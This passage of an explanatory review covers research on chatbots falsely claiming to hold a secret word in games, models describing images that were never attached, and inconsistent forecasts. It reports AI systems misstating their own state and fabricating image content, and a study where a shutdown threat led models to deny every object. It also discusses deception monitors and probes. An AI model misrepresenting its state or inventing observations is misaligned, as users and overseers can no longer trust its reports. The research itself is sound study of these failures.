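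That last offer conflicts with the explanation just before it, because Gemini can't lock in a word mentally if it forgets whatever it doesn't write down. Naming one word would have fixed the choice but given it away, and after naming two examples, Gemini still had to choose again in its next reply. Its account of the game was also partly wrong. Gemini wrote that it had checked the A against every word that fitted the blanks, not one specific word, but the summary names "JUNGLE".

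ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, claimed to be thinking of a five-letter word without an A, and later said that this claim "was role-play". Claude Sonnet 4.5 said its seven-letter word contained an A, and later said it had never had a word.

These confessions are weak evidence, because the question asked the chatbots to "admit" that they didn't have the word if they couldn't see it. A chatbot with the word in a private note might have confessed too, or produced a stock phrase about how AI systems work. The switch from "GALAXY" to "JUNGLE" is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what Gemini said when challenged.

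### Why the conversation is not enough

Baldelli and colleagues also prove a limit on any chatbot that works only from the public conversation. If H is the conversation so far and x is the user's new message, such a chatbot draws its reply y from a probability distribution that depends on nothing else:

y ~ π(· | H, x)

Suppose the conversation contains six blanks and no letters, and the user asks about A. A host with the word "GALAXY" must say yes, and a host with the word "JUNGLE" must say no. But the chatbot's input is the same in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is also the same, and it can't be both 100% and 0%. Writing the word into the conversation would solve this, but it would also reveal the word to the user.

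The proof rules out a hidden word that varies from game to game while the conversation stays the same. It allows a host that always answers as if the word were "planet", because the model's fixed weights could produce that habit without any record in the conversation. The proof also doesn't show that a host will contradict itself. A host could pick a random word that fits everything said so far, answer for that word, forget it, and repeat this at the next turn. Its answers would always be consistent with each other, even though it kept no word between turns.

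The researchers had four open models host 50 games each. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the host to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was one of five candidates, all of which fitted the game so far and one of which was the revealed word. A host passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four, and hadn't given the word away earlier.

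| Model | Conversation only | Earlier reasoning kept | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

Without a private record, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in different copies of the same game. Four existing memory systems didn't help, with pass rates between 0% and 14%. Those systems save and retrieve what the participants have said, and nobody had said the secret word.

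The private notes, the researchers' own proposal, are a short text that the user can't see, with sections for goals, facts and current observations. After each reply, the software has the model rewrite the notes, then inserts them before the next reply. The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the length of the accumulated reasoning. When the researchers let the model decide when to update the notes, the pass rate fell to between 12% and 78%.

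Notes were less reliable in a second task, in which the model had to choose a medical condition and answer a trainee's questions about symptoms. Qwen3 32B passed only 18% of these games with notes, and it often gave the condition away. GPT-OSS 120B passed 50% with a memory system that saves only what participants say. The model named sarcoidosis very often, and a model that keeps choosing the same condition can pass without having stored anything, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.

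### Scoring guesses against no number

A year after those hangman games, ChatGPT's voice mode had the same problem. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) had it host five games of Bulls and Cows, in which the player tries to guess a five-digit number with no repeated digits. The host scores each guess by counting the digits in the right position and the digits that belong in a different position. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

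There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a program to list every one that fits the answers so far. The researchers' program picked each guess at random from that list and read it aloud. ChatGPT said at the start of every game that it had chosen a number. In all five games, it reached a point where no number fitted all its answers, at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. Until then, its answers had narrowed the list about as fast as an honest host's would.

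In the fourth game, six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. The program guessed it, but ChatGPT scored it +2 instead of +5. In the fifth game, ChatGPT gave the same score five times in a row. When the player gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT said in one game that it had forgotten. In the other four games, it named a number, but each was inconsistent with at least four of its own scores, and the number from the first game was inconsistent with all eight scores.

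Contradictory scores don't by themselves prove that there was no number, because a host could have one and score badly. In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to imagine an object and asked it up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials. When the researchers named the object in every question, it still did so in 158, so such errors can be common even when the object is fixed. The same control for Bulls and Cows would give the assistant a number in a hidden message and count its scoring errors. The five games lacked this control, so they show that ChatGPT couldn't host but leave the reason less clear.

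A game without contradictions wouldn't prove that a number existed either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that chose a fresh number at every turn from those still consistent with its earlier answers. Its games took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's. Another simulated host always gave the answer that left the most numbers possible. It never contradicted itself, and its games took 8.37 guesses.

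### Committing to a number outside the model

Kocakir and Ugurdag's remedy takes both the number and the scoring away from the model. Before the first guess, an ordinary program draws a random number and a long random string called a salt, and stores them where the model can't read them. It gives the player a hash of the two, a fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to match with a different number and salt. The program scores each guess, and the model only reports the score. At the end, the program releases the number and the salt, and the player's app computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody changed the number during the game.

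Without the salt, a player could hash all 27,216 numbers and see which one matched. Gemini's offer to restart its hangman game with a hash had the same weakness, since a player could hash every word in a dictionary. The offer also left the original problem unsolved, because a hash can confirm a word but can't store it for later use.

With this method, the assistant can truthfully say that a number is fixed even though the model doesn't know which number it is. The statement is true of the whole system, including the program and its storage.

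### Could the choice exist without being written?

Kocakir and Ugurdag argue that a number the model "decides" on without writing it leaves no trace in the hardware. A running model saves intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them, but the tokens and the model's weights fully determine those results. Randomness enters only when the system selects the next token.

That argument still allows for some unwritten choices. While processing the request to think of a word, the model could compute "GALAXY" in its activations, and later tokens could draw on those activations through attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier parts of a text. The choice would be real, but it would be the same in every replay from that point. Different opening replies, such as "Great!" in one game and "Sure!" in another, could lead the model to choose different words.

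Models can carry forward results they haven't written down. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another to see whether the answer changes. In a loan decision governed by a hidden rule, the model computed the result while reading the input and copied it at later tokens. Replacing the activations of the written reasoning did not change the decision. *Hidden Commitment* (2026), which studies models that silently pick one of two answers, offers preliminary evidence that attention helps carry the information behind the pick.

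Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its prompt nor its training data. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 such models, each with its own word. The method sorts activations into groups and ranks the vocabulary by how well it matches each group. In 17 of the models, the secret word was among the top four matches for at least one group, even though the activations came only from formatting tokens. But training had fixed each word in advance, so these models resemble the host that always uses "planet".

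The evidence so far is mostly against models fixing a secret choice when asked to make one during a conversation. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and inserted the reply "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same activations. When asked which option it had chosen, each model gave answers that ranged across all ten, so nothing had fixed a choice. When the instructions named a secret option, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep a secret choice once they had one.

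Shkolnikov's experiment also casts doubt on an earlier interpretation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) copied a guessing game after each turn and asked which of ten options the model had selected. In the number version, GPT-4o's answer changed at 43% of turns, even though they had set it to always give its most probable answer. They concluded that its internal belief had drifted. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice existed, and almost none when the instructions supplied one. GPT-4o may therefore have had no earlier belief, and may have produced a new answer each time from a longer conversation.

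Huang and colleagues tested whether 17 models had chosen a number by asking them, in separate trials, whether the number they were thinking of was 1, 2, and so on up to 10. If a model has chosen a number and answers honestly, its rates of saying yes across the ten numbers must add up to 1. Seven models said no to every number in all 200 trials. One version of GPT-4o came close, with a total of 1.085. That was probably luck, because its total was 2.18 when there were three numbers to choose from and 0 when there were two.

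These experiments used a few, mostly older models, and training might change the outcome. When Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to keep its answers close to its first one, the share of turns on which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%. A direct test would be to vary the opening of the game, train a probe on the activations just after the model says it has a word, and check whether the probe predicts the word the model later reveals. Patching those activations would then show whether they control the answer. The opening has to vary because replays from a single opening give the probe identical activations, which can't predict different words.

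### Denying an object that is written down

A host that rejects every candidate may have no secret, or it may be denying the one it has. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a version of Twenty Questions in which the model had to choose an object from a list of three to five and write its choice in every reply. Unlike the hangman hosts, it therefore had a record of its choice.

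After a few questions, the researchers copied the game once for each object that was still possible and asked about a different object in each copy. A consistent model should say yes in exactly one copy. They played 300 games in each condition with each of three models. When the instructions contained only the rules, none of the models denied every object. When the instructions included a threat to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

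Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception. The threat clearly changed the answers, and a missing record can't explain that. But their measure counts only the yes and no answers. A model that had written "apple" could switch to "pear" when asked about apples, then truthfully answer no. That would be cheating, but different from keeping "apple" and denying it. Comparing the object written in each copy with the one written before the split would tell the two apart.

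### When the system keeps its reasoning

Whether "I have a word in mind" is true depends partly on software that the user can't see. Many systems delete a model's private reasoning after each reply. According to the developers' documentation that Kocakir and Ugurdag cite, OpenAI now lets programmers keep it, and newer Claude models keep it by default. If a model writes "GALAXY" in reasoning that it can still read at the next turn, it does have a hidden word, and "I have no hidden memory" would be false. The high pass rates in the hangman test when reasoning was kept show that this can work, but only if the model writes the word there.

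When Gemini first said it had a word in mind, its reasoning had just named "GALAXY", so the claim was true then but no longer true by the next turn. GPT-5.1 also said it had a word, but it had shown no reasoning, and nothing in the record suggests that it had one at the time.

### Pretence or a false statement?

GPT-5.1's explanation that it was playing a role is somewhat plausible. The user had asked for a host, and hosts say they have a word. GPT-5.1 also stopped claiming to have one once the user stepped outside the game, as one would expect if it had been pretending. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues used Twenty Questions to argue that a chatbot is more like many possible characters at once than one character who has made up their mind.

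But a child playing shopkeeper who hands over imaginary change misleads nobody, because both players know there is no money. A hangman player, however, guesses on the assumption that there is a word. Kocakir and Ugurdag therefore consider the system's claim to have one a false statement about its own state, even if unintentional. That seems right whenever the player doesn't know how the system works, whatever role the model is playing. It matters more in the medical exercise, where a student could be practicing on a patient whose illness changes between answers.

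Baldelli and colleagues go further and call the chatbots' behavior "deceptive compliance". Gemini's reasoning summary doesn't support that description. It refers to "JUNGLE" as if that had been the secret word all along, with no sign that Gemini had noticed the word was missing and decided to hide this.

Pretence is least convincing as an explanation of Gemini's offer to "lock in" a word, which came after the user had paused the game and asked for honesty. To test for pretence, an experimenter could ask a chatbot, before any game, whether it can keep a word from one message to the next without writing it down. If it says no, the experimenter could then ask it to host a game and mention that the player will bet money on there being a real word. A chatbot that only pretends to have a word as part of the game should refuse or offer to guess instead. If it still says it has a word, pretence doesn't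 explain why it contradicts its earlier answer.

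## Describing images that were never attached

Pretence is a much weaker explanation when a chatbot describes an X-ray it never received than when it plays hangman, because a person who asks what an X-ray shows isn't asking the chatbot to play along. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models describe images they never received. They put together 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from brain scans to license plates, and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without attaching any images or mentioning that they were missing.

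Most of the answers described an image anyway. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about a celestial object, GPT-4.1 named Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro named Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon, each citing visual features such as rings or an ice cap.

### How often models invent an image

Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. They had GPT-5 check whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and counted the answers that did neither:

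mirage rate = 100% − share of answers that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

For example, if GPT-5 flagged 70 of the 200 answers, the mirage rate would be 65%. The models averaged over 60% across all categories. They date from 2025, so current models may do better.

The rate only roughly measures how often replies invent things. "This may be a fracture of the sixth rib" describes a nonexistent image but would not count, because "may" expresses uncertainty. A reply that declined to read license plates for privacy reasons, without mentioning the image, would count even though it invented nothing.

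Small additions to the prompt raised the mirage rate sharply. Researchers who test models on images often include an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With that sentence added, most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. The instruction seems to have worked as an assurance that there was data, rather than as a reason to check for it.

The line "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect, even in the ordinary chat apps, where models otherwise acknowledged missing images more often. A model's mistake is easier to excuse here because the user has given it false information. A test of medical questions used the same kind of line and asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a patient from a missing image, 200 times for each of five types of image. The model named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis combined, and the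 diseases often included heart attacks and melanoma.

### Right answers without the image

Models can also answer many image questions correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues measured this with a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

On MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 college-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 829 correctly without images, or 47.9%. With images it got 76.0%, so its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, was 63%. The four models tested had average mirage scores of 70% to 80% across six such benchmarks.

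Luck contributes to these scores. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, which against an accuracy of 76% gives a mirage score of 33%. The questions themselves also contain a lot of information. The researchers trained a small model that can't process images on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

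So the models may have been making reasonable guesses when they answered multiple-choice questions without the image. The instructions also required them to select exactly one answer, with no option to abstain. Neither explanation applies to the Texas license plate, since the question contained no clue to the number and the prompt didn't demand an answer in a fixed form.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

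Asadi and colleagues then compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 the same questions without images. In "mirage mode", they asked as if the image were there. In "guess mode", they added two sentences in which they told the model that the image was gone and asked it to guess from what it knew and give a reason for its choice.

GPT-5.1 had the same information about the subject in both modes, but it was less accurate in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, guess mode was worse in 23 of the 30 subject categories, better in five and equal in two. If the wording made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 5 would occur only about once in 1,000 tries.

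The researchers suggest that the model has two ways of operating. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the text. When it proceeds as if there were an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in how people write such questions. For instance, test writers might tend to ask about fractures only when the image shows one, so a model that makes up a typical image for the question would include a fracture.

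That is plausible, but besides disclosing the missing image, the added sentences included requests for a guess and a reason, either of which could change how a model works through a problem. The rest of the prompt still contained the instruction to answer from the provided images. A better comparison would request a reason in both modes and add a third, in which the model is told the image is missing but asked to answer as if it could see it. If accuracy recovered in that mode, knowing the image was missing couldn't be what lowered it.

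The experiment shows that framing affects which answer GPT-5.1 gives. It doesn't show a mismatch between what the model reports and what it does, because GPT-5.1 never reported anything about the image. In guess mode the researchers told it that the image was gone, and in mirage mode they didn't ask whether one was attached. To test for a mismatch directly, researchers could ask "Is an image attached?" before or after the same question and compare the reply with how the model answers that question.

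### Asking about the image first

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, ran a test close to that one. They gave 14 models questions paired with four kinds of image: the right one, a different image of the same type, an image of another type, and a black rectangle. In a plain prompt, they told the models to answer directly without explanation. In a second prompt, they told the models to first label the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank, and to decline to answer unless it was related.

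The published mirage rates are shares of all inputs, including the quarter with the right image, so they can't exceed 75%. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives the rate among inputs without the right image, which is easier to interpret.

| Model | Plain prompt: answered without expressing doubt | Labeling prompt: called the image related |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
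| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 100% | 79% |
| BLIP2 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 answered 97% of the questions paired with unsuitable images under the plain prompt and correctly rejected 76% of those images under the labeling prompt. It therefore did both for at least 73% of the unsuitable images. Claude Opus 4.8 did both for at least 61%. These models could usually tell that an image was unsuitable when prompted to label it, but they still answered the question under the plain prompt. BLIP2, a much older and weaker model, couldn't tell under either prompt.

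This still doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 noticed the problem under the plain prompt. The labeling prompt told it to examine the image and allowed it to decline, while the plain prompt ruled out explanations and, for multiple-choice questions, asked for only a letter. In attitude research terms, the question and the action corresponded poorly. The images were also blank or wrong rather than missing.

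A model's label is also not always reliable. Phi-3.5-Vision labeled only 12% of the unsuitable images as related, but that was because it labeled nearly everything unrelated, including many of the right images.

Models can also misjudge whether they need the missing input. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model received either a film's plot summary or its poster and had to name the film's genres. It also had to say whether that input was enough, and what it would answer if it also had the other input. The researchers then supplied the other input.

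For films, the median rate of changed answers was 70.1%, but the median rate at which models predicted a change was at most 9.6% on each of the study's four tasks. Models usually answered that they had enough information, even when more of it changed their answer. Strict scoring explains part of the gap, since adding a single genre counted as a change. The prompt also included a hint that repeating an answer was normal when the other input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that hint for two of the models, the median predicted rate for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, although actual changes were still more common than predicted ones in most of the reworded tests.

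Models also have trouble reporting that part of an object is missing from an image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 images edited to remove an essential part of an object. Asked whether the part was visible, the models correctly said it wasn't for only 39.6% to 70.1% of the edited images, though they were right about at least 94% of the originals. A missing image should be easier to notice than a missing part, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model's report is right and only its later description is wrong.

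None of these studies had a model say whether an image was attached before answering a question about it. An experimenter could put each imageless question in three conversations: one with only the question, one that first asks whether an image is attached, and one that asks this afterwards. Repeating the conversations with the image attached would identify models that say "no" whether or not there is an image. The clearest mismatch would be a model that says there is no image and then describes one. If a model says the image is missing only when asked afterwards, it may not have noticed until then.

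### Two possible sources of a mirage

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that mirages come from two processes. In a "textual bias" mirage, the model answers from patterns in the question without using visual information. In a "spurious image" mirage, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that.

The researchers looked for evidence in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. A model can also ignore an image it has received, so they compared each answer given with an image to the model's answer to the same question without it. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labeled the answer with the image "mirage-like". If the model said, when the image was missing, that it needed to see it, they labeled the answer with the image "non-mirage-like". They then trained linear probes to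 tell the two groups apart.

A probe could succeed at this just by learning topics, for instance if most questions about pneumonia produced mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and kept the questions where some wordings produced a mirage-like answer and others did not. Each resulting pair had the same image and nearly the same question. As a text-only control, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the answers, using only which words occur in them.

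When trained on these pairs, probes of Qwen's main layer activations were right 57% to 72% of the time on the individual benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. The text classifier was right 45% to 59% of the time. For Ovis, the probes scored 65% to 75% and the text classifier 58% to 67%, and on one medical benchmark the probe was ahead by only about one point. The pairing was needed, because without it the text classifier beat Qwen's probes by 16 points or more. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude with high confidence that their probes detect something deeper than wording. The results support this for some benchmarks, but the narrower margins on others make it less certain.

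Another probe, trained on the pairs using the difference between the activations with the image and those without it, did far better, with 71% to 97% accuracy. But the non-mirage group is defined by imageless answers that ask for the image, and the activations came partly from the text of the answers. The probe may therefore have detected little more than the model writing that it couldn't see anything. The text-only control doesn't rule this out, because its classifier evidently couldn't read the imageless answers. A classifier that could read them would have scored close to 100%.

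The case for two processes rests mainly on differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the text of a question helps the model toward the correct answer:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

A positive value means the question text makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on a medical exam, but −0.41 on a set of radiology questions, where mirages were also easiest to detect. Because the text of the radiology questions is so little help, the researchers infer that mirages about radiology come mostly from spurious images.

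The negative value shows that the text was unhelpful, but not that the model represented an image, since the model could also answer many radiology questions with a habitual "yes" or "no". Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two processes as a hypothesis and say that testing it will take methods such as steering. One could train a probe on real slides to recognize kidney tissue, then apply it to GPT-style questions sent without a slide, before the model has written anything. If the probe detected a representation of kidney tissue, and replacing those activations with ones for heart muscle changed the answer, the model would be relying on something like a spurious image.

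### What training leaves out

Neither process requires any intention to mislead. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training on images explains why models don't decline. They compare the best possible model that uses images with the best one that ignores them, and show that the training loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, differs by

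L(ignores images) − L(uses images) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V gives about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the answer to nearly every question beginning "Where is the fracture" is "the wrist", the image adds little, and a model can ignore it and still answer almost as well.

The usual training data also contain no questions with missing images, so training never penalizes a model for answering one. The researchers suppose that a model makes up for the missing image by averaging over the images that normally come with such a question. That could explain the alarming diagnoses, because people tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something wrong.

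To test their account, they trained ten models on questions paired with the right image, a blank one or one of two kinds of wrong image, with instructions to answer only when the image was the right one. Before training, the models gave mirages for 45% to 88% of the unsuitable images. After training, this fell to between 3% and 18%, and mirages about blank images disappeared. But the trained models sometimes declined to answer about the right image. In four training runs of a single model, it declined for 3.5% to 25% of the right images.

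The improvement shows that models can learn to decline, but not whether the original models could already recognize unsuitable images. Training may have taught them to recognize such images, or only how to respond to them. The second seems more likely for blank images, since a black rectangle is easy to recognize.

### When is it deception?

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, classifies these answers as deception. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete, including questions about images that were not available, and rewarded it for admitting this. To measure the result, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. It counted 87% of the older model o3's responses as deceptive,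 and 9% of GPT-5's.

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later for GPT-5.2, splits the test by how strictly the prompt controls the answer's format. "Only output an integer" is an example of a strict requirement.

| Model | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

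OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following instructions when they conflicted with abstaining. That fits the 35-point difference between its two scores and resembles GPT-5.5 inventing readers' reactions to a post when a form required them. But it can't explain why GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the questions when the format was lenient, or why GPT-5.1's rate was the same in both cases.

The test also doesn't match OpenAI's definition of deception. OpenAI says it measures whether the model attempts an answer, which a model could do without misrepresenting its reasoning. If a model reasons that "the chart has seven bars" and answers 7, it has reported its reasoning faithfully, even though there is no chart. OpenAI's broader measure of deception moved in the opposite direction between the same two models, with the estimated rate in ordinary ChatGPT conversations falling from 7.7% for GPT-5.1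 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report deception results from representative ChatGPT conversations but don't score missing images separately, so they don't show whether that problem improved after GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.5 results suggest an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that some of these are false alarms caused by removing identifying details from the conversations.

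To tell deception from a failure to notice that the image is missing, an observer would first need evidence that the model had noticed. One possible source is its written reasoning. OpenAI already uses an automated monitor to read such reasoning, and it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses in ordinary conversations and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On conversations with known labels, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. A similar monitor could count how often a model in the missing-image test writes in its reasoning that there is no chart, then describes one in its answer. Reasoning that doesn't mention the missing chart would be weaker evidence, since a model may notice something without writing it down.

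A linear probe could help show whether a model that describes a missing image has failed to detect its absence. Researchers could train the probe to tell whether an image is present, then compare its readings on imageless questions that the model declined and ones that it answered. If the probe detected the absence only when the model declined, a failure to detect it would be a good explanation for the invented descriptions. If the probe detected the absence equally well in both groups, the information was there but didn't prevent the answer. Even that wouldn't establish deception, because a model can hold information that doesn't affect its reply.

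When a prompt requires an integer, a model that notices the chart is missing and answers anyway is not necessarily being deceptive. It may reason "there is no chart, but I must output a number" and then write 7 only to satisfy the format, even though the answer may mislead the user. The case for deception is stronger if the model had room to mention the problem and instead wrote "As the chart shows, the answer is 7."

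An experimenter could also test whether a model invents images more often when the user can't catch it. The experimenter would tell the model in one version of the prompt that the user can see the list of attachments, and in the other that the user can't. Both versions remind the model about attachments equally, so a model that simply fails to notice the missing image should invent one about equally often in each. Inventing images mainly when the user can't check would be much harder to excuse.

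## Forecasts that contradict each other, and actions that contradict forecasts

An observer can catch some of a model's mistakes without knowing the right answer or what the model detected. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup but a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, because a team must get past the group stage to win.

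### Checks that need no answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general test. The researchers ask a model several questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then look for replies that break the relation. A violation proves that at least one reply is wrong, but not which one. The method works even on systems that outplay every human. The researchers rotated or mirrored the board in chess positions where doing so should not affect the evaluation, and the chess program Leela Chess Zero sometimes valued the two versions very differently. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the values differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions.

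Language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1, and the table gives the share of cases that scored above 0.2.

| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 53% | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Rewordings get the same probability | 31% | 13% |
| Monotonicity | For example, a 100-meter record never gets slower | 42% | 16% |
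| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

The last row looks worse than it is because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two products. A gap of 0.04 is enough to reach the cutoff, while in the negation check the sum of the probabilities has to differ from 1 by 0.2. When the researchers asked the same question four times, random variation between runs accounted for only a small part, less than a fifth, of the large paraphrase violations.

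One can measure how bad a contradiction is by treating the probabilities as prices. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to an event and 0.50 to its negation, and trades at those prices. A trader sells it one ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for $0.50 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1.00, because exactly one ticket wins, and so makes $0.20 whatever happens. If the prices added up to less than $1, the trader would buy both tickets instead. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities allows no such guaranteed profit exactly when it fits some probability distribution.

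Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the guaranteed profit to put ten different checks on one scale. In their version, prices move as the trader buys. For an event priced at p and its negation priced at q, the profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Prices of 0.70 for an event and 0.50 for its negation give a score of 0.043. Paleka and colleagues counted scores of 0.01 or more as violations, and prices of 0.50 and 0.60 score about 0.01. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.1 away from 1, but they score 0.057 because they imply an 11% chance and a 1% chance of the negation, which are very different odds. At the 0.01 threshold, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and the paraphrase check on 56%.

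More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, though this depended on the check and the questions. On those same questions, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts. For negation the correlation was 0.60, but on questions drawn from news articles it was −0.36, meaning that forecasters with more violations tended to be more accurate.

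In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about the next day. They then treated the probabilities as prices for $1 tickets and computed the largest profit per dollar staked that a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit, could make. For example, if prices of 0.70 and 0.50 on two events allowed a guaranteed profit of $0.20, the score would be 0.10, because the bets take two $1 tickets.

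The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The second figure is as bad as giving an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.40. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

The contradictions were mostly between forecasts made in separate conversations. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, its incoherence nearly vanished, so it could give consistent probabilities when the related questions appeared together. Its forecasts became less coherent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. 95% of its answers were identical across five repetitions, so this wasn't random noise.

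### Asking a model to judge its own answer

Another check is to ask a model for an answer and then ask it whether that answer is right. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's answers agreed with its judgments of them.

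A model that approved everything would get a perfect score on a naive version of this test. To prevent this, Li and colleagues sometimes asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer, which it should later reject, or had it choose between two options in random order. Guessing would then be consistent 50% of the time. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, scoring 95% on trivia and 62% on puzzles that involved changing one number in an equation.

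A disagreement between generation and verification doesn't show which one failed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates generative failures, such as naming London as the capital of France, from verification failures, such as rejecting Paris as the answer.

Newer models still give inconsistent answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. They corrected the agreement rates for chance, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a model gave an example of a concept and then judged whether the example was valid, average agreement was 0.89. In a harder test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 (standard error 0.16), which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

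### Consistent and wrong

A model could pass all these checks and still be wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks in Paleka and colleagues' set. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

Making a model more consistent does not always make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions before answering. It became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably better on other checks or at forecasting. Li and colleagues had more success when they trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, only on those of its own answers that it had judged consistently. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and its judgments improved, although the training used no answer key. The results may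 differ because Li's tasks included arithmetic and trivia, where a model that agrees with itself is often right. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when the question is about an election years away.

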